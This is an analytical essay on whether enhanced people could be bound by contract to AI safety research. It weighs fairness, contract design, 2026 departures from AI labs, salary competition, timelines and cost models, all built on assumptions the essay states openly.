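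Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, thinks that many liberal critics have misunderstood Habermas. Pugh finds two arguments in Habermas's work, one about negative freedom (freedom from interference by others) and one about natality, Hannah Arendt's term for the way each birth begins something new that nobody has planned. Pointing out that nobody chooses their genes doesn't fully answer Habermas, because parents and sponsors have intentions and the genetic lottery doesn't. Pugh still thinks that supporters of enhancement who understand both arguments properly can answer them.

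A service obligation would make the worry much more serious. Parents who want a clever child may have no particular plan for her, but a sponsor that pays for one because it needs a researcher does, and the obligation would be a reminder of that plan every working day. She might wonder whether her achievements were her own, and if she wanted to be a musician, she would be disappointing people who had arranged her birth for another purpose. Parents and sponsors could avoid much of this by making no claim on her work.

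An adult who chooses enhancement doesn't face this problem, because the design is partly her own. Neither does a scholar whose sponsor had nothing to do with her birth.

### A duty for enhanced people alone

Two researchers might be equally brilliant, though only one grew from an embryo her parents selected. If ability or an emergency creates a duty to do safety work, both have that duty. A law that drafted only the enhanced researcher would punish her for her parents' decision and leave out someone just as useful. Governments that want to rely on ability should therefore choose people by their ability, whatever its origin.

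An enhanced person can fairly have a duty that others don't if she alone accepted something in return for it. That justifies a bond with an adult who chose enhancement, although such bonds may still burden rich and poor people unequally. Stanczyk objects to schemes under which only students too poor to pay their own fees have to stay and serve. Rich people could likewise buy enhancement and do as they liked, while poor people had to work for years in return. A sponsor could reduce this unfairness by keeping the term short, but only public funding or lower prices would remove it.

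Oberman warns against giving too much weight to unfair shares of a burden. Crime forces law-abiding citizens to pay for police and courts, which is unfair to them, but it would be worse to leave victims unprotected. If a few enhanced people were the only ones who could prevent a catastrophe, it might be right to ask more of them than of anyone else. This argument holds only if there is no fairer way to get the work done. Where many people could help, *Compulsory Public Service and the Right of Territorial Exit* points to a better model, a general duty of public service that citizens owe one another. People could serve according to their abilities, and only some would work on AI.

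Enhanced people might still owe more than others for a different reason. Berkey suggests that in an unjust society, people with unfair advantages may have a duty to do much more of the necessary work than they usually do. If only rich families could afford enhancement, their enhanced children would have an unfair advantage, though through no fault of their own. But the unenhanced children of rich families would have one too, because they also went to better schools and inherited more money. A higher tax on large incomes and inheritances would apply to both groups, and governments could use the money to pay people who wanted to do safety research.

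## Could a bond secure useful safety work from enhanced people?

The closest published proposal to a service bond for enhanced people concerns soldiers. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) considers how drugs, implants and other enhancements should affect the time a soldier has to serve. It suggests that a soldier might reasonably owe longer service after a costly enhancement, because the military has invested in them, and might owe less after a risky one. It does not propose specific terms.

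Many early enhancements would be both expensive and risky. Editing genes in an adult's brain, for example, could damage DNA. The cost is a reason for a longer term of service, but the risk is a reason for a shorter one. A sponsor could resolve this conflict by using the cost to cap the buy-out price and the risk to cap the number of years. If a dangerous enhancement cost 300,000, the contract might require three years of service instead of five, cap the buy-out price at 300,000, and cancel the obligation if the person suffered lasting harm.

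Lin and colleagues also expected enhanced minds to cause commanders more trouble than enhanced bodies. Soldiers accept orders partly because they assume their leaders have better knowledge and judgement, and very intelligent soldiers might stop assuming this. If a research sponsor paid to raise someone's intelligence far above that of its staff, it would make little sense to let the staff choose that person's projects for five years.

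### An enhancement that nobody can hand back

*Super Soldiers or Social Burden?* (Annett, Shook and Giordano, 2025) argues that reversing soldiers' enhancements when they return to civilian life would be as experimental as the enhancements themselves, and that removing a brain-computer interface could do more damage than installing it. Veterans who kept their enhancements might have new career options but would also need continued care.

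A student can give up a scholarship after the first year, but most enhancements would come all at once, so the recipient couldn't stop partway. A doctor who leaves a rural clinic can keep practising without the health ministry's help, but a researcher with an implant might still depend on the sponsor. If the implant needs a new part every five years and only the sponsor's clinic can fit it, the researcher might be afraid to leave even if they could afford the buy-out. A fair contract would guarantee lifelong care to people who leave as well as those who serve, and would pay an independent clinic to provide it.

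*No Longer "Super"* (2025) goes further and argues that armed forces owe long-term care to soldiers who lose their enhancements, because the soldiers compromised their bodies and minds for the state's purposes. On this view, the sponsor may end up with obligations to the enhanced person.

Brown's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* describes a 2023 conference on enhanced soldiers where experts debated whether an enhancement belongs to the soldier or to the state. Some doubted that anyone could give informed consent to certain enhancements, since nobody can know in advance what life afterwards is like. Participants also suggested that enhanced soldiers would probably benefit overall if jobs and medical care were available after they left, much as special forces soldiers gain skills that civilian employers want. An enhanced researcher would have even better job prospects,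 which would benefit the researcher but make a bond harder to maintain.

### Writing "safety work" into a contract

Safety work is work *meant* to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, but intent is hard to test under a contract. Much of the work also makes AI more profitable, since a model that does what its makers want is safer in some ways and also a better product. Tomek Korbak, for example, wrote a doctorate on using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to align language models, and then applied such methods at Anthropic.

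Joe Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is another borderline case. After almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). One sponsor might count this as safety work because it affects how a very capable system behaves, while another might call it product design.

Specialists disagree about such jobs too, so a definition in a ten-year bond is unlikely to settle which ones should count as safety work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed people it considered experts on whether to be open to roles that advance AI capabilities. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that some roles at the leading companies might be extremely harmful, and says many of the relevant considerations are still highly debated.

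The simplest contract would list approved employers. A sponsor can easily check where someone works, but a person at an approved company could spend two years making its models train faster. Listing approved tasks would prevent this, but the list would soon be out of date. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays Axios reporting that in November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models could not be safely released, and that some were debating whether to train new ones at all. A bond that counted preparing models for release as safety work might have required someone to help with a release they now considered reckless.

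A better contract would let the bonded person propose any job and have an independent panel decide whether it qualifies. Time already served should still count if the panel later changes its mind. The panel would sometimes approve work of little value, but the sponsor would at least be using the person's judgement, which it had paid to improve.

### A dispute about leaving

In autumn 2026, people who thought AI was dangerous disagreed about where safety researchers should work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning of a catastrophe. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

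Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who felt trapped. They thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might be taking part in enormous harm if they continued.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, told such people to leave. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that staff at these companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that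 is developing safer AI and wants to recruit. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that one more researcher is unlikely to improve a company's chances much, and that a contract may forbid them from taking important findings elsewhere. Carlsmith, who had studied the risk of AI catastrophe for years, nevertheless decided to join Anthropic.

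If a bond fixed the employer, the sponsor would settle this question years in advance. Had Benton owed Anthropic five years on its safety team, moving to METR would have been a breach, although evaluating AI systems independently is plainly safety work. A bond to the field would have allowed the move without penalty. Even that kind of bond would not help someone who came to believe all such research was making matters worse, so the contract would also need an affordable buy-out or a release on grounds of conscience.

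A fixed posting could also reduce researchers' influence over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the shortage of elite researchers gives them enormous leverage. After some of OpenAI's researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Staff also say they helped to make the company more open to regulation, though OpenAI attributes its policies to what it sees in its own technology. This leverage depends largely on being able to leave, so a company could more easily ignore a bonded researcher who would have to pay a large penalty to quit.

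### A sponsor that changes

A sponsor may be trustworthy when someone signs a bond but not ten years later. Curi notes that many of the leading AI companies began as idealistic research labs. Someone who signed a long bond with one of them early on could have ended up working for a commercial company in a race they never agreed to join.

The rules can also change while people are doing the work. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it described as breaking a "deep level of trust". The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while two of them were helping with an unprecedented safety investigation. In their view, the dismissals had made former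 colleagues afraid to speak.

Whichever of the two conflicting accounts is right, the case exposes a weakness in bonds. Laws like California's protect people from repaying some benefits if their employer dismisses them for reasons other than misconduct, but OpenAI alleged misconduct. Under a bond, these researchers might have received a bill as well as losing their jobs. A contract should suspend repayment until an independent arbitrator decides whether any money is due. Otherwise a researcher who would owe 300,000 on dismissal has a good reason not to report a dangerous model, and such reports are among the most useful things a safety researcher can provide.

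### What a rival would pay for a new graduate

Recent Chinese salaries show what a bonded student might be offered at 22. The most sought-after new graduates earn 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or more a year, and each big technology company hires a few dozen of them, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Doctoral interns on important projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. ChinaTechNews puts elite specialists' pay at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). In Israel, where Talpiot's graduates finish their service at about 27, AI researchers can earn 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026).

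Suppose a bonded graduate would earn $150,000 a year in safety research and has an offer of $700,000 a year elsewhere. By the leaving condition, a $300,000 penalty would keep someone who cared only about money from leaving during, at most, the last six or seven months of the bond.

Rising pay could soon make a penalty set when the student was 18 look even smaller. A researcher quoted in the article on 华尔街见闻 said 2 million yuan had become the least an ordinary AI researcher would accept, double the figure a year earlier.

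The highest pay goes to people with rare experience as well as ability. A headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from scratch. An enhanced graduate would lack that experience at first. But useful safety research may require learning how companies train such models, and that experience would attract higher offers.

### Would they be ready in time?

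A child conceived in December 2026 will be born in about September 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. They could start work in 2049 after a four-year degree, or in 2054 after a further five-year doctorate. An unusually clever child might finish several years sooner, but the embryo selection that parents can buy today adds only a few IQ points. If germline engineering for much larger gains became possible in 2035, the first children to benefit would turn 18 in about 2054.

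Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within the next couple of years (by about 2028). Some advocates of enhancement are planning for 40 or 50 years from now (roughly 2066 to 2076). The table also includes 2040 as an intermediate date, and is based on the assumption that safety researchers must begin work before AI systems take over AI research.

| Case | AI research automated by 2028 | By 2040 | By 2066–2076 |
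|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who accepts enhancement | Ruled out, unless a method appears almost at once | Possible if a method works by the mid-2030s | Possible |
| Young person who signs for a scholarship | Ruled out, because a student who starts in 2027 graduates in about 2031 | Possible for people born by about 2015, who are too old to have been enhanced as embryos | Possible |
| Child enhanced before birth | Ruled out | Ruled out, because the child would be 12 or 13 | Possible, with at least 12 years of work after a doctorate |

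Automation would not necessarily end the need for people, because someone would still have to judge whether safety research done by AI was sound. Enhanced people might be especially good at this, but they would have to be adults by the time the decisions were made. A bond affects what people do once they are trained, so it can't ensure that they grow up in time.

Governments could gain time by slowing AI development. Benton argues that even holding progress at its present pace could be a success, and that the main obstacle is political will. Under the earliest forecast, a child conceived now could help only if the delay lasted about 20 years. A sponsor who expects a delay that long might reasonably invest in embryos, but any other sponsor would do better to fund people who are already adults.

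### Four designs

A bond set before birth would commit a child through a contract with the parents. A scholarship bond signed at 18 would pay for university in return for later service. Debt relief would pay off part of a person's debt for each year of safety work. Funding without obligation would offer good salaries and grants to anyone suitable, with no penalty for leaving.

| Design | Uptake | Completion | Quality of work | Exit |
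|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond set before birth | Some parents might sign, but the child can't | Probably low, because courts would almost certainly not enforce it | Unpredictable, because nobody knows what will interest the child | The adult can refuse, perhaps at the parents' expense |
| Scholarship bond signed at 18 | High among students who need the money, lower among those with the best alternatives | 67% in American medical scholarships, perhaps less in competition with AI companies | Mixed, because some people stay only to avoid the penalty | Buy-out, which a rival employer may pay |
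| Debt relief after service | Mostly people who have debts and already want the work | 93% in similar American medical schemes | Probably good, because people choose when they know the work | Payments stop and the person keeps the remaining debt |
| Funding without obligation | Anyone who finds the work and pay attractive | No fixed term to complete | Probably good, as long as the person stays interested | Free at any time |

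The bond set before birth does worst on nearly every count, even before one considers the moral objections to it.

Debt relief would suit adults who choose enhancement. A bank could lend someone $300,000 to buy an enhancement, and the sponsor could repay $60,000 for each year of safety work. The sponsor would pay only for work it received. But the debt would do little to keep the person in safety work. OpenAI gave employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, and at that rate someone could earn enough to clear the whole debt in under 11 weeks, before tax. People enhanced as embryos would have no such debt, so a sponsor could repay only their student loans.

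### One hundred people under two designs

Suppose 100 enhanced 18-year-olds can all afford university, and 30 of them would later choose safety work without any scheme. One sponsor offers each of the 100 a scholarship worth 200,000 in return for five years of service, and they can buy themselves out for the same amount. Another sponsor waits until they graduate, then pays anyone who does safety work an extra 40,000 a year for up to five years and lets them leave whenever they like.

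| | Scholarship bond at 18 | Funding without obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Would do safety work anyway | 30 (assumed) | 30 (assumed) |
| Accept the scholarship | 60, including 24 of those 30 (assumed) | Not offered |
| Leave before serving and repay 200,000 | 22 (assumed) | None |
| Do safety work only because of the scheme | 14 (60 − 24 − 22) | 8 (assumed) |
| Useful work from each of these people, compared with a willing researcher | Half (assumed) | The same (assumed) |
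| Extra years of useful work | 35 (14 × 5 × ½) | 40 (8 × 5) |
| Net cost to the sponsor | 7.6 million (60 × 200,000 − 22 × 200,000) | 7.6 million (38 × 200,000) |
| Cost of each extra year | About 217,000 | 190,000 |

Under the bond, 38 of the 60 scholars (63%) complete their service, but 24 of them would have done the work anyway, so the sponsor gains only the work of the 14 who were reluctant. Funding without obligation also wastes most of its money on people who would have done the work without it. The two designs have similar results because of the assumptions, and small changes to these could reverse their order.

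The most important guess is how much useful work a reluctant researcher does. No study of a bonding scheme appears to have measured this for research. If reluctant researchers did as much as willing ones, the bond would produce 70 extra years of useful work at about 109,000 each and would be clearly better. If they did a fifth as much, each extra year would cost about 543,000. The bond is better only if they do more than about 57% as much as willing researchers.

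Competition from AI companies could change the result just as much. If these companies bought out ten of the 14 reluctant researchers, the sponsor would recover another 2 million but keep only ten extra years of useful work, at a cost of 560,000 each. The ten would probably include the most able researchers. Under the other design, 40,000 a year may persuade fewer than eight people when an AI company offers several hundred thousand more. If it persuaded four, each extra year would cost 340,000.

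The bonded scholarship is better value if some students can't afford university. Suppose six of the 24 willing scholars would never have become researchers without it. Their 30 years of work then count as extra too, and the cost of each extra year falls to about 117,000, compared with 160,000 for higher pay after graduation. But a scholarship without a bond could have had the same effect on those six, because they wanted to do the work anyway.
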